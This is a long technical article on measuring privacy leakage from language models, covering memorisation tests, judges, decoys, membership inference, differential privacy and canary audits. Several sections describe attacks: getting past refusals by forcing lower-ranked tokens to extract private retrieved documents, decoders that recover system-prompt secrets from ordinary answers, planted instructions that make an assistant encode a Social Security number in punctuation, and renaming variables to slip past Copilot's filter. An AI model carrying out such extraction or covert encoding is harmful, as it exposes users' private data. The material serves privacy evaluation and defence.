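A test that looks only for exact copies of training data can miss leaks. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), using a filter that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence found in the training data, the model has to use another. The output then contains no exact copies above a set length, so an exact-match test would find no leaks. The models still reproduced training passages with a misspelling, different spacing, or "&" in place of "and".

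Something similar happened with GitHub's Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. It had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names in a prompt into French, Copilot completed a well-known function with French names, and the filter didn't catch it.

They also repeated an earlier memorisation test with a looser criterion, counting any output that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. This identified up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching. But they chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it can overcount or undercount memorised passages.

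For a phone number or an email address, the judge can remove formatting differences and then require an exact match. That doesn't work for a diagnosis. An email that explains a colleague's absence by mentioning chemotherapy reveals that they have cancer without using the word, and a judge that counts only word-for-word repetition, like the one in SSP-Bench, would miss the leak. Similarly, Mireshghallah says that with stories, chat models copy less text directly but still reproduce a series of events very similar to the original. Catching these leaks takes a judge that interprets the text, usually another language model, which also makes mistakes.

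### Secrets behind a refusal

A judge normally checks only the model's response. But at each step the model also assigned probabilities to other tokens, and choosing one of those might have led it to reveal the secret.

Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, tested this on assistants that answer questions using two documents from a private database. The attacker asks an ordinary question and adds a request for the private content. Even if the most likely first token begins a refusal, the sixth most likely may begin a copy of the documents. The attack therefore makes the model continue from each of the top-ranked tokens, discards the refusals and ordinary answers, and completes the five most promising continuations. If the model stops copying partway through, a classifier detects this from the model's token scores, and the attack tries the lower-ranked tokens from that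 point.

In an ordinary test, which used several differently worded requests and about the same total resources as the attack, Llama 3 8B looked the safest of the five models. The test recovered a person's complete details from it in 0.8% of cases, while the attack, which used lower-ranked tokens, recovered them in 53.3%. For Vicuna 13B, which looked the least safe, the rate rose only from 49.2% to 53.3%. The attack's rates for all five models were between 53% and 59%, so the large differences in the ordinary test came almost entirely from how often each model's top-ranked tokens led to a refusal.

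The gains were much smaller for training data. Given the text before a phone number in the Enron emails, the chat version of Llama 3 8B produced the right number in 0.8% of cases with greedy decoding and 1.8% with the attack. This fits the earlier prompt-search results, where getting past a refusal helped far more when the secret was in the context.

To check lower-ranked tokens directly, an attacker needs to see the probabilities of the top tokens, or at least be able to ban a token and ask again. Otherwise, they can only sample repeatedly. If the revealing token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, sampling takes about 10,000 attempts on average to produce it, while forcing it takes one. A developer's own tester always has access to the lower-ranked tokens and can check them even if customers never see them.

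### Secrets in ordinary answers

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* describes a leak in which the attacker never asks for the secret and the model never writes it. The researchers put a random number in the system prompts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, which many testers would accept as a pass, but 20 refusals per model are compatible with a leak in up to 14% of responses.

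The attack relies on a small language model called a decoder. The attacker makes up many secret numbers and puts each one in a system prompt they wrote themselves. With each prompt in place, they ask the target model for something like a list of random numbers, and they train the decoder to predict the secret from the answer. They can then use the decoder on somebody else's assistant, as long as that assistant runs on the same model.

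For longer secrets, the attacker can work one digit at a time. Once the decoder has predicted the first digit, the attacker asks for random numbers that start with it, and the decoder uses the answer to predict the second. On Claude Opus 4.6, this recovered all four digits of a secret 82% of the time, compared with 44% without the follow-up requests and 0.01% for guessing. But on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the follow-ups lowered the rate from 44% to 23%.

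Training the four-digit decoder for Opus took 200,000 queries and about $5,000. The attacker pays this once and can reuse the decoder against every user of the model. A decoder for two-digit secrets on a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cost $7.26.

### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

The researchers propose that the leak comes from suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number avoids it even when producing random ones. They measure it as

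$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

Here $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length the model writes, and $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is how often it would appear if every number were equally likely. Opus had a suppression of 0.63 with two-digit secrets, so a protected number that should have made up 1% of its random numbers made up only about 0.37%, and that low frequency is a clue to the secret.

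Avoiding one exact number can't fully explain the four-digit result, because any particular four-digit number would be missing from 99% of lists of 100 random ones. The model must also change something else about its answers, such as how often it uses related numbers or digits. In a separate test with single-digit secrets and real users' requests, the researchers deleted every digit from Opus's answers. A decoder that compared the remaining text still recovered the secret in 61.3% of cases, against 10% by chance.

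There is decent evidence that the instruction to protect the number affects how well the decoder recovers it. In most of the models, when the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered the protected one far more often than chance and the other numbers only at about chance. The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. On Opus, the decoder got 43.3% of digits right under the standard instruction, 64.3% under a long, formal confidentiality policy and 5.4% under a single short line. The decoder was trained only on the standard wording, which could explain part of the drop under the short line but not the rise under the long policy. The test used only ten secrets, so these figures are rough.

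Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secrets more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Opus avoided its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more, so suppression is at best part of the explanation.

### The memory test and the limits of the attack

The researchers also tried the method on personal memories, using an invented user and tasks from CIMemories. The attacker tries to determine whether a particular fact about the user was in Opus's context when Opus wrote an ordinary message. The researchers compared a trained classifier with a language-model judge that looked for the fact in the message. They scored each by its advantage, the share of present facts it detects minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reports. The classifier scored 0.319 and the judge 0.058.

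The classifier detects more memories than the judge partly because it reports memories more often, whether or not they are present. It detected 63.8% of the memories that were present but also reported 31.9% of those that were absent. The judge detected 8.2% and wrongly reported 2.4%. When adjusted to the same 2.4% false-positive rate, the classifier detected 14.0%. Its advantage (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate) was then about 0.116, which is twice the judge's, down from five and a half times. This is still good evidence that a judge that only reads the text misses something. However, the test covered only 15 memories from one user profile, and detecting that a memory was present is easier than recovering its contents.

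The attack on numbers works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and the system prompt singles it out as something to protect. The published rates are the best over 18 prompts and several decoders. Choosing the best result afterwards inflates the rate somewhat, but can't account for 82% when chance is 0.01%. Lists and tables of numbers leaked the most, and creative writing leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

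GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast stayed at chance for secrets of four digits or more. For Grok, this can't be true of every digit, because in the same study all eight models except GPT-5.4 nano gave away the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time.

A realistic context makes the attack much harder. When the context contained other four-digit numbers, a decoder recovered the whole secret from Opus in 0.3% to 2.2% of cases, depending on how the context presented the secret. That is well above chance but far below the 82% in the other test, although the two tests may have used different decoders.

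In the last experiment, a more active attack on a personal assistant, the researchers trained a model to write instructions that make the assistant encode each digit of a Social Security number in its punctuation. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials on Opus and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had revealed the number in about 350 direct requests. An ordinary judge would have caught none of the leaks from Gemini but nearly all of those from Opus, which also wrote the number out openly in 69 trials.

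### Correct answers that are not leaks

A judge can also be right that the model produced a real person's email address and still be wrong to call it a leak of training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how often the prompt had already given most of the answer away. For a secret $s$ and a prompt $p$, they take the longest run of characters that appears in both and divide its length by the length of the secret:

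$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

If the text before a ten-digit phone number contains a fax number with the same first nine digits, $c$ is 0.9 and the model only has to predict the last digit.

Luo and colleagues tested three models from the mGPT family, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded each detail in the training data, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. When they counted only prompts with below-average overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

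Attacks that started from a person's name could also count a guess as a leak. The largest model succeeded 172 times, but 143 of the addresses were at Gmail, mostly with the person's name before the @. The few phone numbers it recovered were all in Russian, and each one's digits also appeared in the email address given in the prompt. The models could produce addresses from documents they had never trained on when the prompt and the address overlapped heavily, so a correct answer doesn't require memorisation.

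Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overestimate the risk to privacy. They have strong evidence that many apparent leaks could be guesses, but weaker evidence that the models memorised almost nothing. They removed every guessable address, including any that the models had also memorised. They also took only one greedy response per prompt, from models that reproduced very little to begin with.

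A correct guess still gives the attacker a real address. But an attacker who has the person's name and employer could often have made the same guess without the model, so testers learn little from it about what the model adds.

A test that accepts several candidates is more likely to count a lucky guess as a leak. Zhou and colleagues argue that their success rates of 1% to 2% on phone numbers can't be luck, because the last four digits alone have 10,000 combinations. This holds if the attacker must choose one number, as their description suggests. If the test allowed 500 different candidates, guessing the last four digits would succeed up to 5% of the time. Their results for email addresses look more like guessing. The attack raised recovery from 1.5% to 36.3% when the prompt named the person's organisation or domain, but only from 0% to 4.4% when it didn't.

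The answer can also come from somewhere other than the data under test. A software project's support address may appear in thousands of documents, so a model that produces it hasn't necessarily memorised the document the tester had in mind. An agent with a web browser may look up a person's employer. In a prompt search, the answer may come from the prompt itself, as it did in one of REBEL's published examples.

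### How false alarms add up

A judge that is almost always right can still ruin a long search. Suppose it wrongly reports a leak in one out of every 1,000 harmless responses, and its errors are independent. In a search of 4,220 responses, the most REBEL could collect for one question, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{4220} \approx 0.985$$

A search that stops at the first reported leak would therefore produce a false alarm on about 394 of 400 questions if the model had no information about any of them. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% per question, the judge could wrongly flag no more than one in about 82,000 harmless responses. Confirming this accuracy would require the judge to assess nearly 250,000 harmless responses without a mistake.

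REBEL's search reported leaks on only 8.25% of questions for GradDiff. Even if all those reports were false, the judge's error rate would be about one in 49,000 if its errors were independent, far below one in 1,000. But a real judge's errors are rarely independent. It may repeatedly misjudge answers to one question and make no mistakes on the others, so false alarms would affect fewer secrets than the formula predicts. A search can also raise the judge's error rate above what it was before the search, because it keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and a prompt whose answers mislead the judge scores as well as one that produces a real leak.

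The simplest remedy is to have a second judge check each reported leak, and never use that judge to give the search feedback. If the second judge also errs once in 1,000 times, independently of the first, and the search continues after a rejected report, the chance of a false alarm falls from 98.5% to about 0.4%. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so a person should read at least a sample of the reported leaks.

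Checking only the reported leaks leaves the misses uncorrected. To estimate those, a tester can give the judge responses that certainly contain the secret, in several forms, and count how many it catches. Suppose it catches a share $h$ of real leaks and wrongly reports a share $f$ of the secrets that didn't leak. If it reports leaks for a share $r$ of all secrets, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

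If a test detects $h = 80\%$ of real leaks and falsely reports a leak for $f = 2\%$ of people whose data didn't leak, a reported rate of 10% means the true rate is about 10.3%. The missed leaks and false reports almost cancel out in the total, but the list of affected people still includes some whose data didn't leak and leaves out some whose data did.

### Decoys and guessing baselines

Decoys, which are comparable secrets that the model never saw, measure false alarms from all causes together. The tester tries to extract them with the same prompts and budget as the real secrets, and uses the same judge. Any success on a decoy must come from guessing, clues in the prompt, or an error by the judge.

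The tester then subtracts the decoy rate from the measured leakage. Let $m$ be the share of secrets that the attack recovers because the model had the data, $g$ the share it would appear to recover anyway, and $b$ the share that fall into both groups. Measured leakage is then

$$L = m + g - b$$

If the decoys are as easy to guess as the real secrets, their rate $D$ is equal to $g$, and

$$L - D = m - b \le m$$

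The difference is therefore a lower bound on genuine leakage, apart from sampling error. It leaves out secrets that the model had memorised but could also have guessed. Luo and colleagues' filter removes the same cases.

Sampling error can be large. If an attack recovers 30 of 300 secrets and 15 of 300 decoys, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The decoys also have to match the secrets closely. If the real addresses follow a company's naming pattern and the decoys are random strings, the attack will recover too few decoys, and correct guesses based on the pattern will still look like leaks.

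A tester who invents the secrets can more easily work out how often a guess would be right by chance. If the secret is a random four-digit number, a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The study of leakage through ordinary answers used invented secrets. As a further check, it also trained identical decoders with the secrets shuffled, so that the answers and the numbers no longer matched. Those decoders did almost no better than chance.

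A guessing baseline also makes results comparable between datasets. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) studies systems that split a model between a user's device and a server, where an attacker tries to reconstruct the user's text from the data sent between them. One attack recovered 64.9% of the tokens in computer code and 63.3% in Wikipedia text. Always guessing the most common token would have recovered 20.3% of the code and 2.6% of the Wikipedia text, so the attack beat guessing by about 45 points on code and 61 on Wikipedia.

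Their framework also guards against faulty attacks, a cause of misses that no judge can detect. A defence can pass only if an attack of the same type beat the guessing baseline by more than one point on an undefended version of the system. The same rule would help in tests of chat models, where a faulty attack and a perfect defence both result in a score of zero.

### Membership inference without the model

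The dataset can cause false alarms in tests of membership inference. An attack has to tell training records (members) from other records (non-members), and a fair test needs the two groups to be otherwise alike. Many models have no suitable set of non-members, so researchers build one afterwards, often from newer text.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested whether "blind attacks" could tell members from non-members without using the language model. WikiMIA, a common benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking whether a passage mentions a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members while wrongly labelling 5% of non-members as members. The best published attack on a real model had identified 43.2% of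 members. A simple classifier based on which words appear in the passage identified 94.7%.

Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight datasets tested, seven of text and one of captioned images. Some leads were tiny, such as 79.9 against 79.6 on one Wikipedia dataset. But a blind attack should do no better than guessing on a fair dataset, so even a tie with the published result is a serious problem.

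Attempts to make the groups more alike often failed. In one set of research papers, the members were from February 2023 and the non-members from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label for submissions to a particular conference. A blind attack based on single words still slightly outperformed the best real attack.

Das and colleagues say that the scores from these evaluations can't show whether the models leak membership, though the attacks might have picked up some real signal. They recommend testing on models whose data was randomly split into training and test sets before training, as the Pile was.

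### Counting documents instead of averaging

Even with a fair split between members and non-members, an average can hide a leak. Membership tests usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, with 0.5 meaning chance. If an attack identifies 5% of members with certainty and can't tell the rest from non-members, its AUC is only 0.525. Most readers would take a score that close to chance as a sign of privacy, even though the attack exposes 5% of members.

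In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested the Pythia models on a fair split of the Pile. A blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.646. Adding a measure of how much of each document the model could reproduce raised this by 0.009, which is compatible with no improvement. But when he tested the documents one at a time, the model clearly revealed personal details from some of them.

Maricato tested Pythia 6.9B on 500 of its training documents, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. He gave the model the text just before each detail, collected 32 responses and looked for an exact match. He then repeated the test with the text from a different document. A document counted as leaking only if the model produced the detail after the right text and not after the wrong one. The model reproduced 26.7% of the email addresses, but only 21.3% of all the addresses counted as leaks. For phone numbers,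 the figure was 9.5%. In total, 83 of the 500 documents counted as leaking.

The check removes details so common that the model produces them anywhere, but it doesn't remove good guesses. The right text may contain the person's name and employer, which the wrong text usually won't, so an address the model guessed from those clues would still count as a leak. Luo and colleagues found that models sometimes reproduce details from unseen documents when the prompt contains strong clues, contrary to Maricato's argument that a model can't do this by chance. Running the same test on documents from the Pile's test set would supply the missing decoys. Until someone does that, the phone numbers are the better evidence because they are harder to guess from a name.

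Results for individual documents also show which kinds of documents leak most often, which an overall rate can hide. Pythia 6.9B leaked details from 16.6% of documents overall, but the rate was 35.8% when the preceding text was code or a similar format and 12.1% when it was ordinary prose.

Maricato compared two versions of Pythia 2.8B on the same test, one of them trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. Before the check for common details, both versions reproduced the details in 77 documents, only the ordinary version did so in 9, and only the deduplicated version in 13. Deduplication had no detectable benefit, but the test was too small to rule out that it reduced the rate of reproduction by a few percentage points. The deduplicated version had also gone through its smaller training set about one and a half times, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

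## What evidence would support a claim that a model is private?

A developer can support a privacy claim with failed attacks, or with a mathematical guarantee based on how it trained the model. Failed attacks don't rule out that another attack would have worked. A guarantee covers all attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it applies only to the secrets its definition includes, and the limit it sets on leakage is often too loose to be useful.

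### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the main guarantee of this kind. Take two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains a particular record and the other doesn't. Training involves randomness, so each set could produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

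$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, adding or removing the record barely changes which models are likely. Aerni and colleagues stress that these probabilities come from randomness in training and in the attack, not from picking a record at random. The guarantee therefore holds for the most exposed person as well as the average one. The value of $\delta$ should be far below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition.

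Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, it limits how far any single example can move the weights (clipping) and then adds random noise. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but usually a worse model.

Repeated sampling, prompt search, reading the weights and fine-tuning all start from the finished model, so the same inequality limits all of them. For membership inference, let $S$ be the set of models for which an attack concludes that the record was in the training data. The inequality then becomes

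$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the chance that the attack recognises a record that was in the data. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the chance that it wrongly reports one that wasn't. With $\delta$ near zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, $\varepsilon = 1$ caps the true-positive rate at 2.7%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the right-hand side is nearly 30, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 1. Exchanging the two training sets gives a second limit, but it still allows a true-positive rate of up to 99.97%.

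The same $\varepsilon$ can give much better protection against extraction. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that if an attacker could guess a secret with probability $\kappa$ without the model, then with the model

$$\Pr[\text{recovery}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta$$

If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret beforehand, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0$ limits the chance of recovering it in one guess to about 0.3%. This limit holds for any number of prompts, because only the attacker's final guesses count toward it. With 100 final guesses, the prior chance rises to as much as 1 in 10,000 and the limit to about 30%.

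### Repeated records and other gaps

The definition protects one record. If a secret occurs in $k$ records, removing it takes $k$ steps, and each step can multiply the probabilities by $e^{\varepsilon}$. The standard conversion replaces $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with

$$\delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the cap for the one-in-a-million secret is 0.3% when it occurs in eight records and 2.2% when it occurs in ten, and there is no cap when it occurs in fourteen. Che and colleagues show that the conversion is somewhat pessimistic. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and two copies, it allows a gap of 0.762 between the true-positive and false-positive rates, but the largest possible gap is 0.632.

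A developer can instead define neighbouring datasets as differing in everything one user contributed, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does. This covers a customer's phone number when the customer repeats it in thirty of their own messages, but doesn't fully cover it when thirty colleagues each quote it in a message.

A differential privacy guarantee covers only the stage of training that used the method. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested Google's VaultGemma, whose original training was differentially private. After fine-tuning without differential privacy, the model revealed 45.8% of the email addresses and phone numbers that occurred 50 times in the new data.

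Secrets in the context are outside the guarantee altogether, because neither of the two training sets that the definition compares contains them.

### How a canary audit works

A programming mistake can break the guarantee without anyone noticing, so testers check it by attacking the model. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the general procedure. The tester flips a coin to decide whether to add a canary to the training data, trains the model, and has an attack score how likely it is that the canary was there. After many repetitions, the tester sets a threshold for the scores, counts the correct and false detections, and calculates confidence intervals for both rates. Rearranging the membership inequality turns the rates into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$:

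$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

*Canaries in the Bank* uses the lower confidence limit for the true-positive rate and the upper one for the false-positive rate, so that a lucky run doesn't inflate the bound. If those limits are 30% and 1%, and $\delta$ is negligible, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.4. A developer who claimed $\varepsilon = 2$ has made a mistake somewhere. The result is compatible with a claim of $\varepsilon = 8$ but doesn't confirm it, because a better attack might have given a bound above 8.

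The number of trials also limits what an audit can find. Suppose an attack is perfect in 1,000 trials with the canary and 1,000 without. Its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, so the bound can't exceed about 5.8. Reaching 8 would take about 9,000 trials of each kind, and nobody can train a large language model that often. Researchers instead put many independent canaries into a single training run and treat each as a trial, as *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes.

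Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, designed an audit for models fine-tuned on private data. They used Gemma 3 12B and the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries in the training data and 3,000 similar ones held out for comparison. To test extraction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and checked whether it produced the next 10. They subtracted the number of held-out canaries the model completed from the number of trained canaries it completed. To test membership, they measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each canary and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the result.

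A language model sampling at high temperature generates the canaries, which are odd but readable emails. Unusual text has more influence on training and is easier to detect afterwards, but completely random tokens may be too strange for a model to learn during light fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting the canaries into the run that produces the released model, which makes the audit more accurate and avoids a second run.

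An audit based on extraction also needs canaries that are hard to guess. Che and colleagues built a simple system with $\varepsilon = 1$ from which an attacker with four guesses recovered one easily guessed canary 41% of the time. This didn't contradict the guarantee, since four guesses without the system would already have succeeded 35.5% of the time. They prove that a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ with $\delta = 0$ keeps recovery below a rate $\tau$ of at most 50%, for an attacker with $m$ candidates, if the secret has at least

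$$H = \varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2 (m/\tau)$$

bits of min-entropy, a measure of how hard the likeliest value is to guess. With $\varepsilon = 8$, 100 candidates and a rate of 1%, this comes to 24.8 bits. A random eight-digit number has 26.6 bits and is long enough, while a random seven-digit number has 23.3 and isn't.

### What audits of language models have found

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B with differential privacy and ran membership inference on the fine-tuning data. Their strongest attack compares the model with a shadow model, which the attacker trains in the same way on similar data. At $\varepsilon = 8$, its average AUC was 0.73 when the fine-tuning data was unlike Pythia's original training data and 0.78 when it was similar. A weaker attack, which compares the model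 with the original Pythia, scored 0.51 and 0.55, so an auditor who ran only that attack would have found almost no leakage.

The results at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cast some doubt on the stronger attack's scores. Its average AUC there was 0.61 to 0.64, but a guarantee that strong allows at most about 0.55 if members and non-members are otherwise alike. Either the training was less private than the researchers believed, or the attack picked up something other than leakage. The second could happen if the shadow model's training data included some of the non-members, because the comparison could then separate the groups without any leak from the model under test. The higher scores at $\varepsilon = 8$ still suggest some real leakage, but probably less than an AUC of 0.73 to 0.78 implies.

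Other audits show how much the result depends on the canary and the training method. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited GPT-2 models after private fine-tuning on the Enron emails, using canaries with tokens new to the model. The lower bound on $\varepsilon$ was mostly above 1 when all the weights were trained, but not always with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers dropped LoRA from that part of the study. A low bound may mean that LoRA leaks less, or only that these canaries don't work well with it.

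Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 410M with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. They found no measurable memorisation and no extraction in any of 28 settings. Only eight settings had a theoretical limit low enough for a violation to have shown up. The results from the other 20 are evidence that private training works well in practice, but they don't test the guarantee.

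They also built models designed to mislead audits. In some, a secret was fully recoverable even though tests based on the model's loss (how badly it predicts a text) found little or nothing. In others, the loss tests flagged a secret that no extraction attack could reliably recover. No audit they tried caught every planted leak. These cases matter most when the company under audit controls the training and wants to pass. Membership scores can also be a poor guide in models that nobody has tampered with. When Noor and colleagues used such scores to predict which canaries an attack would extract, the AUC was 0.69 for a score based on loss and 0.54 for a dedicated membership attack. An audit of whether secrets can be recovered therefore has to include extraction attempts.

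### The most vulnerable records

Aerni and colleagues used an invented defence to show how an average can hide one exposed person, and they found the same problem in real image classifiers. They analysed 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of a standard set of 50,000 images, so that they could measure the risk for each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the leading attack identified 4% of training images on average, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time.

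Training 20,000 models is impractical for almost anyone, but Aerni and colleagues found that 64 models and 500 well-chosen canaries gave nearly the same result. For ordinary training, the canaries were images with deliberately wrong labels, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images instead gave only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

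They then re-examined five defences that offer no guarantee. One, HAMP, hides how confident the model is. The standard attack relies on that confidence and found only 2.1% of training images, while an attack using only the predicted labels found almost three times as many. Another defence trains the released model on synthetic images. It looked like one of the most private on average, but the attack identified 72.2% of its mislabelled canaries, the second-worst result of the five. A third, SELENA, leaked 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7% when each had a near-duplicate in the data. A tester who used the same attack and the same canaries on all five would have missed much of this leakage.

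DP-SGD protected privacy better than all five defences at similar accuracy, even with so little noise that $\varepsilon$ was above 100 million. The defences with comparable accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. An $\varepsilon$ that large gives no useful guarantee, so the evidence for privacy came entirely from the attacks.

Later work follows some of this advice. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) also argues for testing the most vulnerable data, and treats well-tuned differential privacy as the baseline that other defences should outperform. Mitchell and colleagues design their canaries as outliers and report detection at low false-positive rates. But Marek and colleagues still report their main membership results as average scores over ordinary records.

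### A test that found no leaks

The study by Noor and colleagues helps separate the two kinds of evidence because it has both a guarantee and a failed attack. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. The attacker sees the text before the secret and asks the model to complete it. They trained each model in three ways: ordinary training, training with clipping but no noise, and DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

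| Model | Leaked at 10 copies, ordinary training | Leaked at 50 copies, ordinary training | Leaked at 50 copies, clipping only | Leaked at 50 copies, DP-SGD | Accuracy on a reasoning task, ordinary training and DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78.8%, 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.5%, 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 74.6%, 58.0% |
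| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% | 54.1%, 32.4% |

With DP-SGD, greedy decoding extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts, and sampling ten responses per secret extracted none either. The attack does work, since after ordinary training it recovered from two of the models every secret that appeared 50 times in the training data. The noise prevented the leaks, since clipping alone did not.

Part of the protection could come from the models learning less in general. The reasoning task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% accuracy is no better than guessing. A second experiment, with settings tuned for each model, is more reassuring because Gemma 2 kept 79.2% accuracy on the reasoning task at $\varepsilon = 5$ and still revealed none of the secrets tested.

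The figure of 9,600 counts the same 800 secrets in four models and three training runs, which makes the test look larger than it was. Only 80 of those secrets occurred 50 times, and finding no leaks among 80 secrets in one model is compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7%.

Ten samples per secret are also too few to show that a model would withstand a patient attacker. By the formula for zero leaks, a secret that never appears in ten responses could still have up to a 26% chance of appearing in each new one. Suppose that each of the 80 secrets had a 0.1% chance of appearing per response. The test of one model would have found no leaks 45% of the time, although an attacker with 1,000 tries per secret would recover 63% of the secrets.

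The loss measurements are better evidence than the samples. Under DP-SGD, the average difference in loss between secrets in the training data and similar unseen ones was within 0.03 of zero, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 after ordinary training. But this average covers all 800 secrets, so it could hide some memorisation of the 80 most repeated ones. Noor and colleagues had the models' weights, so they could have calculated each secret's exact probability and reported the highest. They acknowledge that better prompts or more samples might reveal more.

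The guarantee applies to each training example, so it is strong for a secret that occurs once. If an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the secret without the model, no attack on the finished model could recover it more than about 0.016% of the time. With two copies in the training data, that limit rises to about 2.4%, and with three the guarantee sets no limit. With four copies, $\delta_k$ alone is above 1, so the standard conversion gives no protection however hard the secret is to guess.

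The guarantee is therefore much stronger evidence than the failed attacks for secrets that occur once, where the attacks mainly help to check that the software worked. The failed attacks are the only evidence for secrets that occur 50 times. Saying that the model "has $\varepsilon = 5$ and leaked nothing at 50 copies" would wrongly suggest that the guarantee and the failed attacks support the same claim.

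### A report for an invented model

A defensible report states its threat model and gives the leakage measured at several query budgets, since a single budget can't show whether leakage is still rising. It also describes the worst-affected secrets, the decoy rate, the cost and the uncertainty. Maricato, for instance, found that 16.6% of documents leaked, with a 95% interval of 13.6% to 20.1%. The report should also name the one model version it covers, because later training can weaken a protection, as Meng and colleagues found.

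Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a chat model on 400,000 support tickets, without differential privacy, and calls the result Concierge 1.2. Before training, testers add 600 invented customers with realistic email addresses to the tickets. Half of the addresses appear in one ticket each, and the other half appear in ten each. The testers keep 300 similar customers out of the training data as decoys. The description of the test might read as follows.

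| Part of the report | Entry for Concierge 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer with chat access, who knows the target's name and the opening of one of their tickets |
| Not allowed | Access to the weights or token probabilities, or fine-tuning the model |
| Attack | One prompt, the best of 40 on a separate group of 100 canaries, with sampling at temperature 1 |
| Judge | Exact match of the address in any response, with a person checking every match |
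| Formal guarantee | None |
| Cost | 900,000 responses for $1,800, or $2 per target |

The table shows the main result, which is how leakage varies with budget. The last column is the rate for addresses in ten tickets minus the decoy rate.

| Responses per person | Address in one ticket | Address in ten tickets | Decoys | Ten tickets minus decoys (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0 points (−0.4 to 2.9) |
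| 10 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7 points (0.6 to 5.3) |
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 7.0 points (3.8 to 10.7) |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 13.0 points (8.7 to 17.6) |

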